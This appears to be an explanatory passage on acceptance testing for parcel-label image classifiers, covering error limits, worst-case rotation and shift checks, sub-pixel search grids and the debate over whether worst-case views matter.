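The number of errors allowed is set below what the acceptable rate would produce on average, so that a classifier is unlikely to pass by luck. At a true routine error rate of 1%, 2,000 parcels would produce 20 errors on average, and 12 or fewer only about 4% of the time. The other two limits give nearly the same protection. A classifier must be clearly better than the limits to have a good chance of passing. With a true routine error rate of 0.4%, it would pass the first check about 94% of the time.

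Now suppose two classifiers take the test:

| Check | Allowed | Trained with random augmentation | Trained with worst-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine errors | 12 | 4 | 7 |
| Parcels with any failing rotation or shift | 12 | 58 | 10 |
| Parcels that fail in more than a tenth of views | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The augmented classifier made three fewer routine errors, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It fails the test because a sender could defeat it on 58 of the 400 parcels by choosing the angle. If the centre used the labels only to choose a van, the worst-case check would be unnecessary and both classifiers would pass.

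The search needs steps finer than a whole pixel. Otherwise, a defence can pass because the grid contains only the changes it was designed to handle. Michaeli and Soudry tested networks designed to ignore whole-pixel shifts. The networks kept their accuracy on a grid of whole-pixel shifts, but did slightly worse than ordinary networks once the grid included half-pixel shifts.

None of the three checks covers a sender who prints an altered label. That threat needs a separate test with optimised perturbations. The tester should use EOT if the angle on the belt is random, and the max-min perturbation objective if a second scanner views the label from another side and one correct reading is enough to stop the parcel.

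### The objection that worst-case views never occur

Critics of worst-case testing object that it makes a classifier handle views that no camera will record, and sometimes they are right. For example, if guide rails stop a parcel from turning more than 30 degrees, a failure at 50 degrees is irrelevant and the test shouldn't include that angle.

The test should also leave out views that hide the object's structure, such as a painting seen from the side. *Not all Views are Created Equal* distinguishes these from uncommon views in which people can still recognise the object, such as a high-backed cushion seen from an unusual side. Uncommon views belong in the test if an attacker can produce them or if a single error would be serious.

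For rotations and shifts, the evidence is mostly against a further assumption behind the objection, that robustness to rare views reduces accuracy on common ones. On ImageNet and CIFAR-10, worst-of-10 training lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by at most about one percentage point and raised it under random transformations, so its main drawback was longer training.

The objection is stronger for other defences. In *PRBench*, adversarial training against pixel changes lowered scores on unaltered pictures by 11 points. Chowdhury and colleagues found that three point-cloud networks designed to ignore every rotation were among the least robust to noise in four of five collections. An operator with a noisy scanner and objects that always stand upright would be worse off with such a design, even though it would do better in a worst-case rotation test.
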